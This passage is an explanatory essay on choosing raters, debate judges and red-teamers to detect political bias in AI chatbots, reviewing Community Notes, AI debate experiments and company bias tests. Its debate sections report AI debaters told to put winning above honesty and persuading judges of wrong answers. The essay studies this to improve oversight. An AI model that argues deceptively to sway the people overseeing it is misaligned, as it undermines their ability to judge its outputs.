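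These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. If searching made everyone rate every article one point more believable, the correlation with journalists' ratings would stay the same, but more false articles would pass as true. Resnick's study also required raters to submit a link and averaged many people's ratings, so one person's bad search had little effect on the average. A company that asks a single annotator to "check online" has neither safeguard. It could ask for the link and have a second person check the source's quality.

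### Coding what a political text says

Political scientists often need to know what position a text takes, which is separate from whether it is true. Traditionally, experts read party manifestos sentence by sentence and recorded the position of each sentence. In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, Benoit and colleagues (2016) gave sentences from British manifestos to online workers and found that combining many lay judgments produced results comparable to the experts' in much less time.

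The task suits lay raters because it comes with written definitions and needs little outside knowledge. Someone can recognise that a sentence favours lower taxes without knowing what lower taxes would do. The task is much closer to checking whether a chatbot has summarised a party's policy correctly than to judging whether that policy would work, so the result does not justify using lay raters for contested empirical claims.

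Trained coders are not a perfect standard either. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) notes that earlier researchers found that experts who coded manifestos made a substantial number of misclassifications. Gara's own study replaced most of the human coders with nine language models from eight laboratories, which placed parties and politicians from the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10. The models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

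Written definitions of the scales also raised agreement. The correlation between two raters scoring the same items was 0.81 without definitions and 0.89 with them. But Gara warns that models trained on overlapping text can share a bias that can't be detected from their answers alone, just as a bias shared by human raters can't be detected from their votes alone. The study still lacks a check against human experts. In a small pilot, giving one model documents to cite changed its scores more than switching to a different model did, so the agreement among the nine models may partly reflect shared impressions.

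Some disagreements arose because the question was ambiguous. The models disagreed most about whether certain parties support their state's basic political order. For a party that had just overthrown a government, some models took "the order" to mean the old regime and others the new one. On review, about two thirds of the widest disagreements came from differences in interpretation. Expert coders would face the same ambiguity, and choosing between the readings is a political judgment.

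Models agree less well with people on whether a text is biased. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had three researchers label news headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict, with labels such as unbiased or biased against one side. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which also runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1. Agreement among the researchers was 0.65–0.68 before they discussed their differences. Agreement between an OpenAI model with no guidelines and the final human labels was 0.338, and it rose substantially once the model had definitions. The models often mistook a biased quotation for the view of the article that reported it.

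Those human labels have the same weakness as a fact-checker's answer key. Three researchers who meet every week to resolve their disagreements may come to share a view of what counts as biased, so a model that labels a claim differently is not necessarily wrong.

A model's errors can also lean heavily one way. Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, used a small language model from 2024 to label tweets as left, centre or right, and it labelled nearly all of them "left". A simple correction, fitted to a fifth of the human labels, raised its accuracy from 45% to 66%. Because the correction fits the model's labels to those annotators' labels, it would copy their political bias as readily as their good judgment.

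### Groups from one political side

Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, asked people factual questions that tend to divide Americans by party, showed them the estimates of others from their own political side, and let them answer again. Estimates became more accurate and the two sides moved closer together, although many had expected each side to become more extreme.

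Perhaps people who know more are surer of their answers and change them less, so the rest of the group moves towards them. The questions had numerical answers that the researchers could look up, so they did not need experts to judge who was right. Even so, in a review of related experiments, Allen's team notes that one-sided and mixed groups both did better than individuals, but mixed groups did better than one-sided ones.

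People in these experiments exchanged numerical estimates anonymously, so they had no reputation to protect. Raters who discuss a chatbot's answer in a group chat might put more pressure on one another. The more useful lesson for a company is probably that raters from the same political side can still improve by seeing each other's estimates, if some of them know the subject.

### How Community Notes combines ratings

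Community Notes, a system on the social network X, is the largest working example of a politically mixed panel. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note publicly only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. YouTube, Meta and TikTok have since tried similar systems, and Meta announced in January 2025 that its version would replace its professional fact-checking programme.

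The system began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, with a simple rule that displayed a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. A large enough group from one political side could therefore get its own notes displayed. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the replacement, known as a bridging algorithm because it rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating as

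rating = μ + h + i + f × g

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The average tendency to rate notes as helpful is μ, and h is the rater's leniency. The rater's position is f and the note's position is g, and their product is positive when the note suits the rater's side and negative when it doesn't. The remaining term, i, is the note's helpfulness to people regardless of their side. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system displays a note if i is at least 0.4.

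The algorithm does not use anyone's stated politics. It estimates all these numbers together by finding the values that best predict past ratings, with a penalty for large values that keeps a few ratings from having too much influence. Two people have similar positions if they have tended to rate the same notes the same way.

Suppose that μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (h = 0), and there are two camps with positions of +1 and −1. One hundred people rate each of two notes, and 90 of them belong to the first camp. If we ignore the penalty, the two rules give these results.

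| | Helpful to first camp | Helpful to second camp | Overall share | 84% rule | i | Bridging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 30% | 84% | Displayed | 0.30 | Not displayed |
| Note B | 80% | 70% | 79% | Not displayed | 0.45 | Displayed |

For Note A, g is 0.3, and the model predicts 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9 for the first camp and 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3 for the second. The first camp's enthusiasm goes into g and does not count towards i. The camps' sizes no longer matter much, as long as the smaller one provides enough ratings to estimate its view. The main advantage over balancing a panel by hand is that the company doesn't need to know its raters' politics.

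The rule selects notes that both camps find helpful, so it easily lets through a false note when both camps share the mistake. It also hides accurate notes that one camp rejects. If many people on one side disbelieved in human-caused climate change, that alone could keep an accurate note about it hidden.

### Accuracy, polarisation and coverage

The evidence on displayed notes is fairly good. *Community Notes* (2025) cites research finding that notes with "helpful" status tend to be accurate in at least some domains, but points out that bridging does nothing about misleading posts that nobody writes a note for. *Trust the crowd* reports that crowdsourced fact-checks reduce people's confidence in misinformation as effectively as expert ones. This finding is about persuasion, though, and a wrong note could also persuade people.

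Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the bridging rule took effect on 28 February 2022. The estimated positions of contributors and notes became less clearly divided into two camps, including among people who contributed in both periods. The share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, but these interactions were less neatly organised into two opposing groups.

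Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.155), so the study could not show that the notes improved. The researchers could not compare X with an otherwise identical platform that kept the old rule, so growth in the number of contributors or changes in the news may explain some of the decline in polarisation.

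Coverage is the system's clearest weakness. Bertani and colleagues cite earlier findings that only about 13% of posts with at least one note ever display one, and that the note takes an average of 26 hours to appear. Half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. If the remaining reposts kept halving at that rate, about 95% of all reposts would happen before the average note appeared. *Community moderation and the new epistemology of fact checking on social media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025), a review of the wider field, concludes that community efforts cannot replace professional fact-checkers.

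Delay would matter less to a company that rates chatbot answers before training, but low coverage could matter more. If the company kept only the comparisons that raters from both camps agreed on, it would discard many of the contested empirical claims it wanted a balanced panel to judge. Its chatbot would then learn little from human feedback about guns or immigration, and would keep whatever political lean it had picked up from its training text.

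### Rewarding raters for agreeing with the result

In September 2022, Community Notes began scoring contributors by whether their ratings matched the final status of each note. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues studied the effect using ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 and interpret the results as a sign that contributors in the smaller camp began to vote strategically with the larger one.

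The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. People who were active before the change shifted more than newcomers. Among 1,202 contributors active before and after it, the correlation between a rating and how well the note suited the rater's side fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial subjects such as politics and international conflict also received fewer notes relative to other subjects.

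Some of these numbers can be read more favourably, because the link between people's ratings and their politics would also weaken if raters were becoming less biased. Bertani's team also found that the two camps had been growing less distinct since March 2022, six months before the scores were introduced, so part of the shift may already have been under way. Neither study had correct answers for the notes, so it is unclear whether the smaller camp became less prejudiced or kept quiet about real mistakes. The fall in notes on controversial subjects fits the second possibility better, because raters who had become fairer would have no reason to avoid those subjects.

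Alimohammadi's team proposes weighting contributors by how consistent their ratings are after the model accounts for the note, the person's leniency and the person's political position. Someone who often disagrees with the majority can keep full influence if they do so consistently. In the Community Notes data, this method predicted new ratings better than the existing one. However, predicting ratings accurately doesn't establish what is true, because a contributor can be consistently wrong.

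Companies often score paid annotators by how much they agree with other annotators, which gives the annotators a financial reason to follow the majority's politics. Agreement would then rise, and the company might conclude that its annotators had become more reliable. It could remove much of this incentive by basing pay on a hidden set of items whose answers come from official statistics or the source document, and by not penalizing disagreement on other items.

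## Debate judges with political priors

When Resnick's raters looked for evidence, they found it themselves or used links that other people had found, whereas in a debate two AI systems supply it. Researchers have tested debate with judges who held strong opinions about COVID-19. It made them more accurate than a single AI adviser did, although the comparison has weaknesses and did not involve experts.

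### Why a second advocate might help, and when it would not

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues an assigned side that may be wrong. A judge who supports gun control might hear the adviser argue that permit laws have been proved to save lives. The claim fits the judge's views, so the judge has little reason to look for flaws in it. In a debate, the opposing AI would point out that RAND concluded only that such laws may reduce homicides.

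A biased judge may not recognise a good objection. A judge who gives too little credit to arguments they dislike can watch a fair debate and end up more confident in a mistaken view.

Suppose the argument for the correct answer multiplies a fair judge's odds on that answer by 16, and the argument for the wrong answer divides them by 4. A judge who starts out correct gives the correct answer initial odds of 3 to 1 (75%), and one who starts out mistaken gives it 1 to 3 (25%). A one-sided judge discounts arguments against their starting view, so a factor of 16 shrinks to 4 and a factor of 4 shrinks to 2. The table shows the probability that each judge assigns to the correct answer after hearing both arguments.

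| Judge | Correct adviser alone | Wrong adviser alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts correct, fair | 98% | 43% | 92% |
| Starts correct, one-sided | 98% | 60% | 96% |
| Starts mistaken, fair | 84% | 8% | 57% |
| Starts mistaken, one-sided | 57% | 8% | 25% |

Debate corrects the mistaken judge who weighs both arguments fairly. The one-sided mistaken judge stays at 25%, because they discount the better argument so much that it only cancels out the worse one, which they credit in full. If they discounted it more, the debate would move them further from the right answer.

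In this example, one-sidedness also helps judges who start out correct. Such a judge falls to 43% when fair to a wrong adviser, while a more stubborn one stays at 60%. But a company cannot rely on this advantage for questions whose answers it doesn't know.

Overseeing AI through debate assumes that the correct side has the better argument. If an AI system can argue for a falsehood as persuasively as for the truth, debate gives even a fair judge no reason to change their mind.

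### The COVID-19 trial

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges by their beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

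Each judge read a factual claim, such as that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospitalized COVID-19 patients, marked it true or false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then answered again after three rounds of argument, writing a comment or question in each. In consultancy, one AI adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer, so it was wrong about half the time. In debate, two AI systems argued for opposite answers, giving opening arguments, rebuttals and closing arguments. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all these roles and was told that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". A session took about 11 minutes, and the researchers kept 448 sessions of each kind.

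| Judges | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the arguments | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| Everyone, after the arguments | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Mainstream, after | about 56% | about 71% |
| Sceptical, after | 64.3% | about 69% |

Debate raised judges' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy, in which a judge talks to a single adviser, lowered it slightly. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Having broadly correct views about the pandemic apparently did not protect judges from an adviser who was wrong about a particular claim.

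The data don't show that sceptics resist bad advice better than mainstream judges, because the difference between the two groups under consultancy could easily be chance (P = 0.11). The difference in their gains from debate, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, could easily be chance too (P = 0.13 for the interaction). The sceptics' gain was not statistically significant (P = 0.2). Its margin of error is about 9 points, with a little over 200 sessions in each condition, and larger if we allow for the same people judging several claims. The data are compatible with debate doing nothing for sceptics or helping them as much as it helps mainstream judges.

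The confidence ratings show the same pattern as the accuracy figures. Rahman and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, which is the average squared error, so lower is better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, roughly the score of someone who is 90% sure every time and right 60% of the time. Those judges would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

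The conference version of the paper adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage for debate of 4–10% across the two subjects. The COVID-19 advantage was 10 points, so the lower figure presumably comes from climate.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

All 68 participants did consultancy first, which gave them practice at the task. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Before hearing any arguments, these 51 were only 1.8 points more accurate than the full group, so they did not know much more about COVID-19. But arguments should especially help people who read them carefully, so some of the 10 points probably comes from choosing such people.

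The trial also does not measure a partisan gap, because the researchers sorted people by belief but did not record which answer to each claim each group would prefer. That preference is hard to determine for some claims, such as that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus, or that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Someone who thinks masks are useless could accept or reject the claim about masks without changing that view. Some judges may have had strong views about the pandemic but none about the claim they were judging.

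The results also do not show that debate exposed flaws in the way its supporters hope. Two AI models classified the persuasive strategies in each session. Debaters presented conflicting evidence on 67% of claims, compared with 43–56% for consultants, but pointed out an inconsistency or fallacy on only 7–8%. Judges were therefore mostly weighing one set of evidence against another. Each side could cite web pages from a pool that contained reliable sources for the true version of the claim and misinformation for the false version. Judges saw the citations but could not read the sources.

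### Why mainstream judges might have slipped

If the mainstream judges' decline is real, repetition may explain part of it. PsyPost's *repetition boosts belief in false climate claims even for climate science advocates* describes two experiments in which repeating a climate-sceptical claim made it seem truer even to people who generally supported climate science. A judge in consultancy hears the case for one answer three times, and when the adviser is wrong, nobody presents the other side.

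People with settled views do respond to a single AI adviser. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, conversations with a chatbot significantly weakened the specific reservations of people with doubts about climate change, while a message about the scientific consensus did not. Participants' earlier beliefs made no difference to the size of the effect, although Republicans moved less than Democrats and independents. About 35–40% of the effect remained a month later. The chatbot argued for the scientific position, but the same openness would make people vulnerable to a chatbot arguing against it, which is the situation debate is meant to guard against.

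### An adviser that is usually right

People who check a real chatbot know that it is usually right, so they may trust it too much and see confirmation of its answers in whatever they find. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this problem with 192 people recruited through Prolific. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They then questioned an older OpenAI model and answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time, and its own answers were right on three of the four questions.

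Half the participants first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. This resembles a debate with a single round and no rebuttals.

Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have done better by copying the model's answers, which were right 75% of the time. People who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, with no overall benefit detected. The arguments did make people defer less to the model. Talking to it multiplied the odds they gave to its answer by about 5 without the arguments and by about 3 with them. In an unplanned analysis, those who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (P < 0.001). However, their stated probabilities fitted the results slightly worse than the other group's.

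Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly, according to the published counts. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. If the model had been wrong half the time, like the consultant in the COVID-19 trial, these rates would give an average accuracy of 60%, the same as Rahman's judges achieved in consultancy. The match is partly luck, because the subjects and instructions were different, but it suggests that much of debate's advantage in the COVID-19 trial depended on how often the consultant was wrong.

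Even the 38% overstates how well the participants did. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant broke the rules, already knew the answer, apparently entered the wrong choice by mistake or learned nothing useful. In the other 40, participants caught a wrong model by drawing out contradictions or piecing information together, which lowers the rate from 38% to about one in five.

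Online research did not solve the problem. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues had people check a model's long answers on the web, some with the model's guidance on how to do so. People with and without guidance became more confident in the answers, including the incorrect ones. Aslett similarly found that searching can increase belief in false news, and people in Recchia's study already had reason to trust the source they were checking.

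None of the questions in the first study divide people by politics, so the study shows deference to an AI system rather than political loyalty. The two could reinforce each other, because a judge who already believes that a gun law works has a second reason to stop looking for mistakes when a usually reliable chatbot agrees.

### AI judges with human personas

Companies increasingly use AI models to judge other models. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge debates using personas based on their human participants, including their age, education, politics and answers to questions about COVID-19. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time with a persona and 69.8% without one, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

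The 78.5% accuracy comes from debates in which the debaters knew the judge's persona and could tailor their arguments to it. When they did not know it, accuracy was 77.3%. Telling both sides about the judge's beliefs therefore did not visibly reduce accuracy, at least with debaters that were instructed to persuade but not trained on the judge's verdicts.

A sceptical AI judge may not behave like a sceptical person. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges' verdicts 66.1% of the time with personas and 67.9% without them, so the personas didn't help it imitate people. Two judges who are right 78% and 70% of the time would agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. A persona also can't remove what the model learned about COVID-19 in training, so a model told to be a 60-year-old who distrusts vaccines may write differently but still use medical knowledge that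 the real person lacks.

To look for bias in such personas, Dash and colleagues (2025) assigned political personas to models and gave them the gun-ban table from Kahan's experiment. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, cite that work as evidence that personas can bias a model in ways similar to human motivated reasoning. The table's correct answer follows from arithmetic, so a model without a persona has no obvious reason to make more mistakes in one political direction. If it does so after being told to be a conservative or a liberal, it is imitating a partisan's errors as well as their opinions.

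Pate and colleagues tested ten models without personas on four earlier experiments, involving 8,558 people, that had tried to change how people reason. For example, some participants were told they would have to justify their party affiliation, which made them follow their party more closely. The models did not react to these interventions as people had. Across the conditions, no model's average opinions correlated strongly with the human averages, and the models' ratings of argument strength matched people's ratings only weakly or moderately. Some models declined to answer so often that the researchers could not include them in several comparisons.

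A model without a persona is a poor substitute for a human judge who has political loyalties. Not reacting to reminders about party loyalty could be an advantage in a judge, but a model that doesn't react to them can still lean to one side.

Personas can also have uneven effects. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with a politically neutral persona did not strongly endorse messages that used persuasive techniques, and that partisan personas made endorsements much more polarised. Models with a left-leaning persona endorsed messages less when the messages used such techniques, but this drop almost disappeared with a right-leaning persona. A debate judge needs to discount rhetoric, and in this study the persona instruction changed how well models did so. A company that writes personas for its AI judges is choosing the political make-up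 of the panel, and should test the personas on items with known answers, as it would test people.

### When both debaters are wrong

The COVID-19 claims were either true or false, so one debater was always right. On many contested empirical questions, the best answer lies between the two positions people argue for. For example, one debater might argue that permit laws certainly reduce homicides and the other that they make no difference, when the research supports neither.

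Experiments with AI judges suggest that debate can mislead a judge when both sides are wrong. Elasky and Nakasako had two AI systems each propose a solution to a coding problem and defend it. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was correct 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% under consultancy. They argue that a judge who watches two confident systems answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. The debates changed 21% of the verdicts the judge would have given without reading any arguments, while consultancy changed 4.6%.

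*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports the opposite danger on code, logic and maths problems. A consultant that could keep arguing its case led the judge to wrongly agree much more often than debate did, or than a consultant that gave only an opening statement. The two findings are compatible. In an ordinary debate, the opponent has a reason to attack a wrong answer. When each side promotes a different wrong answer, the attacks may do little except make it seem that one of the two must be right.

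Programs can be tested and proofs checked, so these results may not carry over exactly to political claims and human judges. When both sides of a debate could be wrong, the judge should be able to answer "neither". Alternatively, the company can have the systems argue for and against a single carefully worded claim, such as "there is conclusive evidence that permit laws reduce homicides", so that one side is right.

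### Knowledge, conviction and the choice of judge

None of these studies was designed to vary the judge's expertise. Rahman's team chose people by belief and recorded their education, but their statistical models adjusted for politics, place of residence and experience with chatbots, not education. Recchia's team chose questions that people without specialist training would find hard. Numeracy correlated weakly with accuracy (r = 0.25) but was not a significant predictor once they accounted for other factors. The personas included a level of education, but giving a model a less educated persona does not remove its knowledge.

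The best evidence about judges' knowledge is indirect. In an earlier experiment, people working with a chatbot answered hard questions better than either the people or the chatbot alone, which was credited to the way participants cross-examined the chatbot. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who went beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. Much of the success may instead have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise copying the chatbot. If so, human judges were useful because they knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models learn more, and today's models know far more than the ones in these experiments.

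Knowledge should still matter when both sides cite sources. If each side cites one study, a lay judge can do little more than count them or go by how official they sound. A criminologist may know that one study has a serious flaw, or that a later review gave it little weight. Suppose that, in the earlier example, such knowledge halves the force of the wrong argument, so that the argument divides the odds by 2 instead of 4. The fair judge who started out mistaken then ends at 73% instead of 57%. The one-sided judge who started out mistaken ends at 40% instead of 25% and still gets the answer wrong. A company would need to look for knowledge and fairness separately, since knowledge doesn't guarantee fairness. Even the court judges who ignored politics in Kahan's legal cases were divided about climate change.

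It is less clear how much a judge's convictions reduce accuracy. After the COVID-19 debates, the sceptics were only about two points less accurate than the mainstream judges, with a wide margin of error. But these sceptics had been selected for engaging thoughtfully, and their verdicts did not affect the AI systems. The trial therefore can't settle Irving and Askell's worry that debaters will learn to exploit a judge's bias. A bias too small to matter in one verdict could still have a large effect after training, as it can with annotators' comparisons.

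In the COVID-19 trial, the choice between debate and consultancy made a difference of 10 points, much more than the judges' beliefs did after a debate. This does not establish that the protocol matters more than the person, because the trial compared a favourable version of debate, with selected judges and one side always right, to an adviser that was wrong half the time. In Recchia's study, where the adviser was usually right, showing people both sides made no significant difference overall. It did seem to help when the adviser was wrong, and those are the cases oversight is meant to catch. A judge who simply agrees with a good model will have high average accuracy, so a company comparing protocols should report accuracy separately for the items its model gets wrong.

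Some precautions apply to any judge. Asking judges for a verdict before the arguments begin lets a company see whether debate moves them towards the truth or only towards their own side. GPT-4o's verdicts depended partly on whether the correct debater spoke first, so the speaking order should be random. Access to the cited pages, which Rahman's judges lacked, would let someone with modest knowledge check whether a source supports the claim, while an expert could spend the same time assessing the quality of the source.

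The missing experiment would randomly assign specialists and lay people from both political sides to debate or consultancy. A separate group would first establish which political side finds each claim congenial, and the claims would include some on which both debaters are wrong. By the rule of thumb from the numeracy experiments, measuring the difference between specialists' and lay people's gains from debate to within 10 points would take about 1,600 independent verdicts. That is nearly twice the number of sessions in the COVID-19 trial, and more verdicts would be needed if each person judged several claims.

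## Red-teamers, and whom AI companies choose to test for political bias

Annotators and debate judges assess the answers they are given, while red-teamers look for faults. A company averages annotators' ratings, but it lists every fault that any red-teamer reports. Strong political views can therefore be useful in a red-teamer, even though they are a drawback in an annotator.

### Adding up faults

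Suppose a chatbot has ten political faults, five unfair to the left and five unfair to the right, and testers mainly notice the ones unfair to their own side. If each tester finds four of the five faults unfair to their side, two testers from the left will find four or five faults between them, while one tester from each side will find eight.

Real testers sometimes notice the other side's faults too. If testers work independently and tester i has a probability pᵢ of finding a particular fault, the chance that at least one of n testers finds it is

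1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose a partisan tester has an 80% chance of finding each fault that is unfair to their own side and a 10% chance of finding each of the others. An even-handed tester with the same average success rate has a 45% chance of finding each fault. The table shows how many of the ten faults each team should find on average.

| Team | Two testers | Ten testers |
|---|---|---|
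| Partisans from one side | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Even-handed testers | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| Partisans, half from each side | 8.2 | 10.0 |

Two partisans from opposite sides do better than two even-handed testers because they rarely find the same fault. Ten partisans from one side find hardly more than those two. The team doesn't need equal numbers from each side. Eight partisans from one side and two from the other would find 9.9 faults, whereas an 80–20 split among annotators can heavily tilt a trained chatbot.

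Red-teamers on both sides miss some faults because they lack the subject knowledge to spot them, such as when a model confuses permitless carry with other concealed-carry laws. The same arithmetic is therefore a reason to add people with different knowledge as well as different politics.

### Looking harder at unwelcome arguments

Experiments support the assumption that people notice faults more readily in what they disagree with. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, gave American students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger but spent longer on arguments for the other side. When asked to write down their thoughts, they mostly supported the arguments they agreed with and raised objections to the others. Students with strong views or a lot of political knowledge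 did this most.

A company would not want an annotator to behave this way, but much of a red-teamer's job is to spend extra time on an answer and think of objections to it. However, Taber and Lodge didn't check whether the objections were sound, and a tester who objects to everything is not much help.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, offer some reassurance on that point. They had people solve logic problems and explain their answers, then showed them one of their own explanations as if someone else had written it. Among those who didn't notice it was their own, more than half rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it when it was wrong than when it was right. The problems weren't political, so the result shows only that people can evaluate an argument better when they don't think of it as theirs.

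Both political sides seem to apply this kind of scrutiny. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2019) combined 51 experiments and found that American liberals and conservatives favoured information that suited their politics to about the same degree.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested chatbots that the researchers had deliberately slanted to the left or right. Most participants recognised the direction of the slant, and they felt politically further from a chatbot on the opposite side than from one on their own. The difference was moderate (Cliff's δ = 0.29), so a randomly chosen participant with an opposing chatbot would report greater distance than one with a matching chatbot about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. A single tester is therefore a fairly unreliable detector of slant, which is another reason to use several.

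### Finding a fault and judging how serious it is

There is little direct evidence on how testers' backgrounds affect what they find in AI systems. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected almost 39,000 attempts by crowd workers to make chatbots misbehave. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers made about 80% of the attempts. A politically balanced red team could therefore still produce one-sided tests if its most active members share the same political views.

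In *STAR*, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) studied attacks aimed at particular demographic groups. They had members of the targeted group assess the results, and found these assessors more sensitive to the harm than other people. The groups were defined by traits such as race and gender, so the study doesn't show how Democrats and Republicans would differ. It also doesn't show how much of the extra sensitivity came from noticing things that others missed and how much from judging the same things more severely.

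That distinction matters because someone has to decide whether each reported fault is real and how urgently to fix it. These decisions are also ratings, and they show the same partisan gaps as other ratings. Even without a political divide, Ganguli's reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

Suppose a balanced red team reports four faults that are unfair to the left and four that are unfair to the right, and the reviewers are all from the left. If they accept 90% of the reports about unfairness to the left and 60% of those about unfairness to the right, they accept an average of 3.6 and 2.4 reports respectively. The company then fixes 50% more faults that hurt the left than faults that hurt the right.

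Partisan testers will also report some answers that are fair, and these false alarms add up just as reports of real faults do, so a company that hires partisan testers needs better reviewers. It could check the reviewers' severity grades with a swapped-version test like the one modelled on the water-container case.

### The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic run

Companies also test for political bias with fixed sets of prompts. The set OpenAI described in October 2025 covers 100 topics, each with one neutral question, two mildly slanted ones and two emotionally charged ones. On border policy, the charged liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, an OpenAI model, scores each reply from 0 to 1 for faults such as the tested model presenting political opinions as its own or amplifying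 the user's anger. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower (less biased) than OpenAI's earlier models.

In OpenAI's test, charged liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI did not say who wrote the questions or what the writers' politics were, so this result has at least two explanations. The models may be less objective when answering angry liberals, or the writers may have been better at imitating angry liberals than angry conservatives. In the second case, the test would miss faults that a real conservative's questions would expose.

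OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual replies show signs of political bias, but most questions people ask it aren't about politics. If one reply in 1,000 were political, nearly 10% of the political replies could be biased and the estimate would still be correct. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the US midterm elections, refers to the same evaluation and gives no new figures.

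Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test built from 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for similar help from opposite political sides, such as essays in favour of each party's healthcare policy. The main score measures even-handedness, meaning both replies show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

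Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 "instead of human raters" to grade even-handedness. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of judgments, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed with each other on 85%. Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent than people. But graders that agree can still share a political lean. The human disagreement might have been useful if it came from liberals and conservatives noticing different faults. Anthropic doesn't give the human graders' politics or qualifications, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

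The AI graders did not always apply the same standard of even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but failed to do what the user had asked. A person who wanted the task done would probably have noticed that failure.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported results from the same prompts, again graded by a Claude model, in its system card (a technical report on a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Without added instructions, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for its predecessor. That would mean about 23 failed pairs instead of 69. Most of the improvement came from requests for funny political stories and requests to persuade the user of a position. With scores this close to the maximum, researchers can no longer learn much about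 new models from the test. Red-teamers who write new prompts might still find faults that it doesn't cover.

Like the experiments on judges, the paired design has the advantage that nobody has to write an answer key. But treating both sides equally can be inaccurate. If one prompt asks for evidence that humans are causing climate change and the other for evidence that they aren't, a chatbot that makes both cases look equally strong will score well even though it misleads users. Anthropic lists factual accuracy as a separate goal, which the even-handedness score doesn't measure.

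### How the questions change the result

In June 2026, The Washington Post tested six chatbots and reported a much larger political lean than the companies did. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, and even models marketed as conservative leaned left more often than not. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, presenting both sides in 93% of cases.

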